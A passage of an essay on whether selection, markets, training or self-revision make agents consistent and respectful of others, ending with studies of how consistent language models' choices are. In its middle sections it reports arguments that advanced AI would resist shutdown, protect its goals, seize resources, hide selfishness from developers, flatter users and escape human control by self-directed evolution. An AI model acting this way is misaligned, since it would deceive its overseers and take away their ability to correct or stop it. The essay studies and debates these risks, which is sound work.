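They also prove an equivalent version of the test that involves no probabilities. A voluntary trade fails if some weighting of the parties' utilities gives a total that does not rise in any possible future. With equal weights, Ann and Bob's total is $2 in both futures, with or without the bet.

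The bet also selects poorly for accurate beliefs. If the true probability of a high price is 0.6, Ann's belief is much closer to the truth than Bob's, but she still has a 40 percent chance of losing everything she owns. In the asset markets described earlier, accurate traders gain on mistaken ones by staking only part of their wealth on each outcome and betting many times.

Gilboa and colleagues stress that people can make such bets without being irrational, because a market brings together people who happen to disagree. They mention a proposal by Eric Posner and Glen Weyl for a regulator that would have to approve new financial products, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

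### Contracts that shelter irrational agents

Conclusions A and B can conflict because some contracts, such as insurance, protect people from the effects of their own bad choices. Suppose careful drivers cause 1 unit of damage a year and careless drivers cause 5. If the two types are equally common and an insurer cannot tell them apart, everyone pays a premium of 3, and careless drivers no longer lose wealth relative to careful ones. An insurer that can tell them apart will charge careless drivers 5. A single crash then no longer ruins them, but they still lose wealth relative to careful drivers.

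Employment has a similar effect. An employer bears most of the profit or loss from an employee's decisions, while the employee gets a wage. An employee with cyclic preferences can still act consistently at work by following rules that someone else wrote, and her wages replace the money she wastes outside work.

People can also pay someone with better judgement to decide for them. The trader who thought a fair coin lands heads 60 percent of the time lost about 2 percent of his wealth per toss relative to an accurate rival. If he paid her 1 percent of his wealth per toss to invest for him, he would fall behind only half as fast, even if his beliefs stayed wrong. Where advice is cheap, most capital may therefore be invested according to good rules even if people who reason badly remain in the market, though they must at least be able to recognise a good adviser.

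### Visible preferences as a substitute for contracts

People also cooperate where no court would enforce an agreement. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered what is now called the indirect evolutionary approach, a way to model how this might evolve. In these models, an individual chooses according to her utility function, but her material payoffs determine how many offspring she has. Selection then acts on utility functions through the behaviour they produce, both in her and in other people who can see what she wants.

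Suppose a guilt-prone player feels as bad about cheating a cooperator as she would about losing 3 units. Cheating is then worth only 5 − 3 = 2 to her, as it was under the contract, which is less than the 3 she gets by cooperating. She feels no guilt about defecting against a defector. If all players can see each other's preferences, two guilt-prone players can safely cooperate and earn 3 each, while players in every other pair defect and earn 1 each. When a share p of the population is guilt-prone, guilt-prone players earn 1 + 2p on average and the rest earn 1.

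In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a general version of this result, that only efficient outcomes can be stable when preferences are fully visible. A few newcomers can always upset an inefficient outcome by treating the existing population as everyone else does and cooperating with each other.

Guilt can survive only if preferences are visible. If nobody can see them, partners treat guilt-prone and selfish players alike. The selfish player then earns 5 instead of 3 from a partner who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 from one who defects, so guilt dies out. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, makes this point about the approach in general. He also objects that even where people can display their preferences, the most successful type would be a mimic that shows all the signs of guilt without feeling any.

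Suppose 90 percent of a population are guilt-prone, 10 percent are mimics, and nobody can tell them apart. A guilt-prone player who cooperates with everyone earns 2.7 on average, and a mimic earns 4.6. The mimics multiply, and once they exceed half the population, even guilt-prone players prefer to defect, because a partner who looks trustworthy is more likely than not to cheat them.

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. A more cunning player uses more resources but can sometimes deceive a less cunning partner about her own preferences and plans. They divide the resources that the extra cunning uses by the chance that the deception works, and call the smallest such ratio across levels of cunning the effective cost of deception. In games like this one, cooperation is stable exactly when the gain from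 cheating a cooperator is no greater than the effective cost of deception.

The gain from cheating is 5 − 3 = 2. If cunning costs 1.2 units and works half the time, its effective cost is 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4, which exceeds the gain, so cooperation survives. A mimic earns 3 + 0.5 × 2 − 1.2 = 2.8, less than an honest player's 3. If cunning costs 0.8, the mimic earns 3.2 and spreads. Universal defection is also unstable, because newcomers who recognise one another can cooperate among themselves, so the model has no stable outcome at this lower cost. This conclusion depends on Heller and Mohlin's assumption that equally cunning players can read each other's preferences.

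Heller and Mohlin note from earlier work that cooperation can also spread without any visible sign if players tend to meet others of their own type. If half of all encounters in this game are between players of the same type and the rest are random, players who always cooperate outgrow those who always defect, whatever their starting shares.

### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued that human emotions serve as commitments of this kind. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he gives the example of blushing, which embarrasses a liar but benefits anyone known to blush, because people trust her with opportunities they would not offer to someone whose face would not reveal a lie. A blush is also hard to produce or suppress at will, which makes mimicry difficult.

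Frank later extended the argument to other emotions in a book that Collins (2012) summarises in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. Guilt restrains people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger drives them to punish cheats even when punishing leaves them worse off. Suppose a victim can give up 1 unit to take 3 from the person who cheated her. After a one-off encounter, she would do this if she were angry, but not if she were only calculating her own gain. A potential cheat who expects her to be angry would get only 5 − 3 = 2 from cheating, so he does better to cooperate.

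Frank's theory requires people to recognise who is trustworthy at a rate well above chance. Suppose half of a population is guilt-prone and each player reads a partner's type correctly with probability a. When a guilt-prone player meets someone who looks guilt-prone, he is guilt-prone with probability a, and he is both guilt-prone and recognises her as such with probability a². She wants to cooperate only if he is more likely than not to do the same, so a² must exceed 1/2, and a must be at least 71 percent. At 75 percent, guilt-prone players earn about 1.72 on average and selfish ones earn 1.5.

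Experiments give this part of the theory limited support. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) filmed students for a few seconds before they made their choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They then paid people around the world for guessing those choices correctly. Some saw the video, some a photograph, some only the player's gender and some only an identification number. People who saw the player or knew the player's gender guessed better than chance, but videos helped no more than photographs, and neither helped more than knowing the gender alone.

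Other studies are less favourable. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* found that people could not accurately pick out defectors just after talking with them, and that guessers did not agree with one another. *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* (Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano, 2024) tested photographs and reached the conclusion stated in its title. These findings do not rule out better judgement among people who have known one another for years, but they indicate that faces are a poor substitute for contracts between strangers.

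A record of past behaviour is harder to fake than an expression. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people keep many agreements only because breaking them would end valuable future dealings. Suppose two players cooperate until one of them cheats, and then both defect in every later round. The cheater gains 2 extra units today but loses 2 units in each later round, so cheating brings no expected net gain if the chance of another round is always at least 1/2. Reputation can thus enforce some agreements without a court among people who expect to meet again or whose partners talk to each other.

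### Honouring preferences and valuing them

A merchant who delivers goods only to avoid a court fine respects her customer's preferences out of self-interest, as a constraint on what she does. If she would deliver the goods even without the threat of a fine, she values those preferences and treats them as a reason to act.

Frank's theory explains how selection can produce people who value others' preferences. According to *Virtue is a grace*, an essay in the magazine Prospect, the key is to separate immediate self-interest from ultimate reward. An honest person may do well in the long run because others trust her, but they trust her because she does not calculate each time whether honesty will benefit her. A person who did calculate this would cheat whenever she was sure of getting away with it.

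In the dilemma with a payment of 3, a player who cares only about her own payoff will cooperate with a cooperator if the chance of enforcement is above 2/3. A player who also cares about her partner's payoff needs less enforcement. If courts enforce the contract half the time, she will cooperate if she gives each unit of her partner's payoff more than 1/3 the weight of a unit of her own. Without courts, that weight must be above 2/3.

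When courts always enforce contracts, both kinds of player cooperate and earn 3, so selection favors neither. It may even disfavor the player who values others if she also makes sacrifices for people to whom she owes nothing. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* similarly finds that once agents can commit directly to an action, caring about others is no longer the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Reliable contracts therefore weaken the selection pressure for respect as a reason, even though they strengthen the case for respect as a constraint.

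Courts are run by agents too. A defector who stands to lose 3 units in court would gain by paying the judge 2 to rule in his favour, and a judge who cares only about her own income would accept. A higher court could punish her, but its judges could take bribes too. Rival officials, appeals and public scrutiny make corruption riskier, so less depends on any one judge's honesty. Each of these safeguards still depends on someone being willing to report a bribe when they would earn more by staying silent.

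## What takes the place of selection in designed agents

A designed agent may be the only one of its kind, have no offspring, own nothing and sign no contracts. None of the pressures described so far would then act on it. If such an agent chooses consistently or respects what others want, something else must have made it do so.

Four processes could take the place of selection in designed agents. Training adjusts one system towards an objective, developers choose among versions of a system, customers choose among finished products, and an agent may revise itself. The first three premises of the selection argument concern variation, inheritance and growth, and the table shows what corresponds to them in each process.

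| Process | What varies | What carries over | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The parameters of one system | The adjusted parameters | A better score on the training objective |
| Choice by developers | The versions they build | Parameters, code, data and methods | Good results on the developers' tests |
| Choice by customers | Competing products | Revenue, and methods that rivals can copy | Purchases and continued use |
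| Self-revision | The changes an agent considers | The version it adopts | Progress towards the agent's present goals |

Premises 4 and 5 do not carry over automatically. Consistency and the consent of others matter only if they affect what counts as success.

### Training towards an objective

In gradient descent, a training program measures a system's error on a set of examples and changes each of the system's parameters slightly:

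new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope

The slope is the rate at which the error rises as the parameter increases. If the slope is 4 and the step size is 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.04. The next step starts from the new value, so changes that reduce the error persist without any agent dying or replicating.

This process produces consistent choices only if inconsistent ones raise the error. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes a company board that votes on three options. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's ranking can be consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

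Suppose a developer trains a system to agree with these three people about each pair. A system that follows the majority on every pair agrees with a randomly chosen member two thirds of the time. Any consistent ranking goes against the majority on at least one pair, so a system that follows one agrees at most 56 percent of the time. Training would therefore favour the cycle. The developer could prevent this by first fitting a single score to each option and training the system on the scores, but that would be a design decision.

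A system that scores well on an objective does not necessarily pursue that objective. Suppose some photographs of cats and dogs are so blurred that even the best classifier gets 10 percent of them wrong. The classifier could get every photograph right if the test contained only dogs, so an agent that wanted accuracy would try to change the test. In *Let’s talk about “Convergent Rationality”* (2019), the machine learning researcher David Krueger reports that typical classifiers do not seem to do this even when they have the opportunity.

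Training can also produce respect for others' preferences if raters mark down behaviour that ignores them. But a system that behaves well only where raters are likely to look gets the same score as one that treats people's wishes as a reason to act.

### Developers choosing among versions

Developers keep and improve the most capable systems and drop the others, which Bales counts as a selection pressure. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that people also decide, at least at first, which systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow.

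Inheritance is much looser among designed agents than in biology. According to *The Selfish Machine*, developers share improvements across lineages and sometimes replace large parts of a design at once. A useful trait can therefore spread to a rival's next system even if the original system does not multiply.

Developers use tests to choose which version of an agent to keep, so their choice depends on what they test. Suppose one version solves 90 percent of test tasks but reverses 5 percent of its choices when the order of the options changes. Another version solves 88 percent and never reverses a choice. A developer who counts only solved tasks will keep the inconsistent version.

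Even a developer who knows about the reversals may have better things to work on than fixing them. Bales notes that people usually take advantage of others through fraud, threats or superior information, and consistent preferences protect against none of these. Improving a system's knowledge of financial markets might save it more money than removing its preference cycles.

### Customers choosing among products

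Competition for customers moves quickly, at least in AI capabilities. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the lead on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, about once every seven weeks.

Such short leads give a product little time to outgrow its rivals. If the leader's user base grows by 5 percent a month relative to the others, it gains only about 8 percent in seven weeks. Selection among products can still influence development, because developers see what sells and copy it. But the index measures capability, so we cannot infer from the 17 changes whether customers reward consistency or respect.

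Competition does little to correct faults that customers overlook, as with hidden bank fees. A customer who asks an assistant a question once will not notice that a different wording would have produced the opposite answer. Inconsistency loses sales only if it causes visible failures, such as when an assistant books a flight, cancels it and books it again.

Customers reward attention to their own preferences. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that this makes AI submissive or even sycophantic, meaning it flatters users and confirms what they already believe. This can harm users with unrealistic beliefs. Commercial selection also gives no weight to people who buy nothing. If a landlord and a tenant are in dispute and only the landlord pays for an assistant, selection favours an assistant that serves the landlord.

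### Omohundro's argument for self-revision

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI could become rational without belonging to any population. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes tendencies that he expects in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is to approximate the behaviour of a rational economic agent.

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes how a system with a goal can pursue it by changing its own software. An improvement made today can be very valuable because it helps in every later decision. One obvious improvement is to remove preferences that waste resources. For example, a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles until it ran out of fuel.

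Omohundro thinks self-revision could go further than evolution or markets, which act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A system that examines itself can also remove weaknesses that nobody else has found yet. Suppose a flaw has a 1 percent chance each year of making the system lose 50 units of resources. The expected loss over 100 years is 50 units, so a repair that uses 10 units is worthwhile even if no rival exists yet. Omohundro limits the claim to repairs that don't use too many resources.

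This argument supports conclusion A but not conclusion B. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off, and it would take resources regardless of whom it hurt. It would also protect its goal from change, since a future version with a different goal would win fewer games.

Omohundro mentions an exception that he credits to Carl Shulman. A system might add a desire for retaliation to its goals and reveal this to others to deter them from harming it. This is the same kind of commitment as anger in Frank's theory. It would make others respect the system's preferences without making the system respect theirs.

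Omohundro cites the $8 billion human self-improvement industry as a sign of how strong the drive to self-improve is. *AI prediction case study 5* replies that many people do not want to improve themselves in his sense. Some reject high-powered careers, and the Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. The legal scholar Peter Salib also disputes that AI will have this drive, as the title of his *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) indicates.

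### What self-revision takes for granted

A system will repair its inconsistencies only if it already cares about the losses they cause. The agent in the earlier example pays one unit for each of three swaps and ends up with the option it started with. If it judges each swap separately, it sees three improvements. It recognises the loss only if it compares the end of the series with the start and would rather have kept its three units. To repair the inconsistency, it must also understand that its preferences caused the loss and be able to change them.

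Even such an agent may not want the repair. Bales considers an AI that is designing a successor and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. Suppose it prefers A to C instead. It will then pay to exchange C for A, even though the first AI prefers C.

Krueger uses the term "convergent rationality" for the idea that AI systems become more rational as they become more capable. He suspects that the strong version is wrong, because self-improvement may have limits that depend on where a system starts. He compares this to counting up from 0 by ones, which reaches ever larger numbers but never an infinite one. Similarly, a system might keep improving by its own standards without ever adopting a fundamentally different way of reasoning.

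A commenter on *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* gives an example in which revision does correct an error. An AI is rational except that its programming makes it certain that 51 is prime, so it can never discover that 51 is 3 × 17. But if it builds a successor, it has no reason to program the belief in, because it expects any competent successor to work out such a simple fact. The successor then does the arithmetic and finds that 51 is not prime. The commenter concedes that this agent was already almost fully rational, and that less rational agents, such as humans, might not correct themselves this way.

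Krueger also considers how training could lead to rationality. If a task is complex enough, the simplest solution may be a system that contains what researchers call an inner optimiser, a process that pursues goals of its own. Krueger thinks this picture is broadly correct. On this view, training could produce a goal-seeking agent that nobody set out to build, and that agent might then revise itself as Omohundro describes.

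If rationality is mostly a design choice, developers could make a system safer by limiting its rationality, for example by having it ignore distant consequences. But systems can get around some limits without rewriting themselves. OpenAI trained simulated robots whose control program had no memory, and believed that some of them stored information in the position of their arms.

Selection could matter again at this point. Krueger suggests that random changes and evolution-like pressure might push AI systems past limits that self-improvement would not cross. Random changes don't tend to make any one system more rational, but among many systems, those that happened to improve could multiply.

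### Avoiding losses without maximising expected utility

Later writers developed Omohundro's idea into a more formal argument. Its premises are that agents that violate the axioms of expected utility are open to a sure loss, and that advanced AI will avoid sure losses. Its conclusion is that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected utility. Bales rejects both premises as stated.

The first premise fails for continuity, the axiom that if one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. An AI that considers some catastrophe infinitely bad would pay a penny to remove a 10 percent chance of it, and also a penny to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. This violates continuity, but the AI gets something it wants for each penny, so it suffers no sure loss.

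Completeness may fail too. Bales cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argued in 2023 that the threat of exploitation gives AI no reason to have complete preferences. An agent can avoid a sure loss without ranking every outcome. Suppose it prefers a violin and $1 to the violin alone, but ranks neither against a piano. If it accepts any swap that is not for something worse, it might trade the violin and $1 for the piano, then the piano for the violin, and so lose $1. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up, in which case it keeps the piano.

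Following the rule does not give the agent a ranking of the piano and the violin. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the violin and $1 to the piano, but it does not. Like the couple with the apples and pears, it resists exploitation even though no single utility function describes its preferences.

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness still succeeds for his purpose, which is only to predict behaviour. An observer who sees the agent take the piano and then refuse the violin could describe it as preferring the piano. But the agent could instead have kept the violin and $1 at the start, so the observer could not have predicted the choice from the agent's preferences.

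Bales objects to the second premise because avoiding every possible exploitation may not be worth the effort. Some weaknesses will never attract an exploiter, while perfect consistency can require an impossible amount of calculation. An agent that describes the world with 300 yes-or-no features would have to consider more than 10⁹⁰ possible states. It can use a coarser description but may then miss something important.

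He accepts the weaker conclusion that the threat of exploitation will probably push AI closer to maximising expected utility than it would otherwise be, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. Even so, we can predict little about what an AI will do until we know its preferences, because any behaviour fits some utility function if the outcomes are described finely enough.

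### Whether competition will make AI selfish

What an AI wants might depend on competition among the people who build it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this competition would favour selfish systems. His argument, as summarised in *The Selfish Machine*, is that AI systems vary, later systems inherit features of earlier ones, and the market removes those that do badly. On this argument, companies and governments will hand over more decisions to AI to beat their rivals, and the most effective agents will tend to be deceptive and power-hungry, with few moral constraints.

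In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has mostly produced gentle animals, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. They argue that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and that Hendrycks moves from the minimal conditions to blind selection without justification.

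Boudry and Friederich call house cats only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated because people decide which ones to build and release. Domestication does not make them safe, since some breeders select fighting dogs for aggression and an army could do the same with AI.

Hendrycks's best reply is that competition can prevent the breeders from choosing what they want. A company that insists on a cautious system may lose its market to one that does not. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. Security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am.

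They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has far more uses and engineers do not understand its inner workings. They point out that plant breeders also worked without knowing about DNA, and that their potatoes were sometimes poisonous. They use the comparison to show that selection can follow human aims even when the breeders do not understand the mechanism. But such selection can also produce a dangerous trait that nobody wanted, which may worry people more than whether the trait counts as selfish.

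Hendrycks also replies that an intelligent system might understand what its developers are looking for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would already need to be selfish to have a motive to deceive its developers. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

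Testing makes the remaining selfishness harder to find, but it doesn't by itself make selfishness common. Suppose 0.5 percent of versions are openly selfish, 0.5 percent hide their selfishness and the rest are harmless. If tests remove 90 percent of the openly selfish versions and nothing else, the share of selfish versions that hide their selfishness rises from 50 to 91 percent, but these versions still make up about 0.5 percent of the total. Selfishness becomes common only if it also helps a version succeed, for instance by making it more profitable. Hendrycks expects that it will, while Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to expect this.

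In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper warning that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, selection will probably favour greater cognitive capacity in these systems, which may erode human control. This weakens the comparison with dogs, because a developer who selects for intelligence may get a system that is better at escaping selection.

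Boudry replied that the danger is further off than they suggest. A response on Boudry's blog describes computer viruses as a natural experiment. They have spread on their own since the 1980s, sometimes in forms designed to keep changing, but have never come close to taking over the internet. The comparison is reassuring only as long as self-copying AI systems are no better than viruses at finding resources and evading removal.

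In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) noted that Boudry agrees with them about the threat from uncontrolled evolution. They appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Their original paper distinguished "breeder" settings, which people control, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use this distinction until there are measurable thresholds for when a system is too capable of evolving.

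Both sides thus see the greatest danger in AI systems that reproduce without supervision. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". Such systems would compete for computing time and money, and selection could then favour those that resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich add that superintelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of undergoing blind selection. That would not necessarily be safer for people, since the systems would choose by their own criteria.

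Even unsupervised selection can favour AI that helps people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI populations that depend on human support. In the model, helping humans slows an AI lineage's immediate reproduction but strengthens the people who support it. A lineage that mixes helpful and self-directed behaviour can therefore grow fastest in the long run, much as one that mixes bold and cautious choices can when its members face the same risks. But if the help is not targeted accurately enough, selection favours giving none.

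### What a designer must supply

A designer who wants an agent to choose consistently has to define the options and penalise inconsistencies among them. Ten options form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the agent's preferences within any group of three could form a cycle. Real tasks have far more options, so the designer has to decide which inconsistencies matter most. Bales's weaker conclusion suggests starting with common situations and those in which someone could profit from the agent's mistakes.

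Designers must decide separately whether an agent will respect others. Selection tends to remove concern for others when nobody can see it, as it did with hidden guilt in the prisoner's dilemma. A designer can build that concern in, but must then decide whose preferences count and how to measure them. For example, approval ratings from paying users would leave out the preferences of everyone else.

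A designer may also want an agent to respect people's refusals even when its own interests give it no reason to. An agent that needs nobody's consent has no reason to accept being switched off unless someone has designed it to. In his summary of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry suggests that AI should have no self-preservation instinct at all. He compares this ideal to an animal in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten.

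Finally, these traits have to survive later changes to the system. Suppose each update has a 2 percent chance of damaging a given trait. Without further testing, the trait has a 36 percent chance of surviving 50 updates. If the developer tests for the trait after every update, and finds and repairs 90 percent of the damage, the chance rises to about 90 percent.

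## How consistent the choices of AI models are

Large language models are programs trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and usually trained further on human ratings or task results. None of them has ancestors that reproduced or traded, so researchers can use them to test a strong version of the contrast claim, that an agent chooses consistently only if selection made it do so. The test is imperfect because the people who wrote the text did have such ancestors.

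### The revealed-preference test

Economists can test an agent's consistency from its purchases at different prices. If the agent buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, the choice shows that it likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second bundle was cheaper, the choice shows a strict preference for the first, assuming the agent always wants more of something. The choices are consistent if these comparisons never form a cycle that includes a strict preference, a condition called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy this axiom exactly when some utility function fits them all (Andrews 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

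Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, it buys five pears. When the prices are swapped, it buys five apples. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for $5. The first purchase reveals that it strictly prefers five pears to five apples, and the second reveals the opposite, so no utility function fits both.

The efficiency index measures how serious such a violation is. For a given fraction e, a rejected bundle counts as affordable only if it costs no more than e times the budget. The index is the largest e for which the choices are consistent, so a fully consistent agent scores 1. In the example, both rejected bundles cost half the budget, so the index is 0.5.

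A trader could exploit this agent by buying, at each set of prices, the bundle that the agent will want at the other set. She would pay $5 for each bundle and sell it for $10. The same plan would lose money against an agent that always spends half its budget on each fruit, because she would pay $12.50 for each bundle and sell it for $10.

The agent that splits its budget passes the test by following a simple rule. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applies the test to a worm and points out that an agent can pass without reasoning.

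### GPT-3.5 compared with people

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. The researchers told the model to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same kinds of task to 347 Americans. The table shows the average efficiency index.

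| Task | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, GPT scored higher than people on every task and higher than the 0.918 average in earlier studies of people. The test could detect inconsistency, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated the axiom.

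GPT's scores fell sharply when the presentation changed. Stating prices as points per unit instead of units per point left every budget the same, so it should not have affected a consistent agent. Some human scores fell too, but GPT's fell further. Chen and colleagues suggest that in unfamiliar formats the model may have relied on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split".

### Rankings of outcomes and tasks

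Later studies use larger models and simpler choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then sampled groups of three outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 percent of the groups, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices.

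More capable models also came closer to maximising expected utility, in that the value they placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

The models were also inconsistent in a way that people are. Mazeika and colleagues had them choose between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later. OpenAI's GPT-4o discounted delayed money steeply at first and then more gradually, as people tend to do, and this pattern fitted larger models better than smaller ones. An agent that discounts this way, dividing the value of a payment n months away by 1 + 0.2n, prefers $1,000 today to $1,100 next month, but prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. If it applies the same rule a year later, it will switch to the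 $1,000.

A model that ranks outcomes consistently can be generous or selfish. When GPT-3.5 divided payments with a stranger, its choices fitted a weight of 0.51 on its own payment, compared with 0.74 for people. But GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Neither result shows how a model would treat someone whose consent it needed.

These choices had no consequences for the models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead required 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to start work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions, most of them from Quora, and answered one question from each pair. More capable models again produced fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67).

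Part of this trend may come from position bias, a tendency to pick an option because it is listed first or because it is listed second. If researchers shuffle the order, a model that always picks the first option produces cycles as often as one that chooses at random. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60. In a similar experiment with work tasks from nine industries, leaving out seven biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

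Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because choices that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever the cause. This fits the selection argument, which is about what agents do. Studies that average over both orders, such as Mazeika and colleagues', can therefore make models look more consistent than they would be in use, where a model usually sees the options in only one order.

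### Position, irrelevant options and risk

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured these effects separately. They asked 12 models to choose between portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

After correction for position, every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and 86 to 100 percent of the preference chains that could be checked were transitive. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models heavily favoured one label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score for transitivity and the worst possible score for treating identical options equally.

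Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, because the model's client gets the same portfolio either way. The bias could still cost the client money if the second portfolio carried a fee too small to overcome it.

Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the first two also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Based on average scores, the odds changed by about 17 percent for the least affected model and by a factor of about 15 for the most affected. Such changes usually don't reverse which option a model prefers, so they matter most when two options are nearly equal.

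All 12 models were averse to risk. Buchanan and Foster describe their choices with the formula

value = return − β · (standard deviation² + return²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Their estimates range from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Consider one portfolio with a return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, and another with a return of 14 percent and a standard deviation of 35 percent. Qwen's β gives them values of 8.5 and 9.6, so it favours the riskier one. Ministral's gives 4.3 and −2.2, so it favours the safer one.

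None of these models had ancestors that lost offspring by gambling, so the evolutionary explanations of risk aversion cannot apply to them directly. Buchanan and Foster also found that further training could give Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) a risk attitude chosen in advance. They tried one attitude that was nearly indifferent to risk and one that was clearly cautious, and the model's choices closely matched both.

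### Exploitation and instability

Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues exploited language models with Dutch books and money pumps in 2025. He also cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, though fewer in models that reasoned longer before answering.

When a money pump exploits a model that owns nothing, the person the model is trading for bears the loss. The loss therefore affects which models survive only if customers or developers notice it.

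Hadfield and Koh consider the evidence on AI behaviour insufficient, and cite Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who dispute whether language models have stable preferences at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of choice. According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its purchases much less consistent. Andrews suggests testing consistency within one role at a time. If a model is consistent only within a role, it may be more accurate to treat each role as a separate agent.

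Even a stable ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. One ranking per model and topic predicted 94.4 percent of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models to translate texts and write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

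The rankings did not appear to work as motives, because the models did not work noticeably harder for outcomes they preferred. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake favoured the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better. When told directly to make an effort, they produced the version judges favoured 76.8 percent of the time. The models also wrote worse when the prize would fund something harmful.

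The rankings may exist only in answers to questions about preferences, or the models may not have believed that a sponsor would really fund anything. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that Zhou and Ackerman's near-perfect rankings predicted effort poorly. If a ranking affects only answers to questions about preferences, selection for better work would neither preserve nor remove it.

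### Imitation, training rewards and scale

The choices of large models rarely form cycles, which shows that an agent can choose consistently in many settings without having reproduced or traded. Selection on the agent itself is therefore not necessary for this kind of consistency. Selection on human ancestors might still have been necessary, if the models copied the trait from people.

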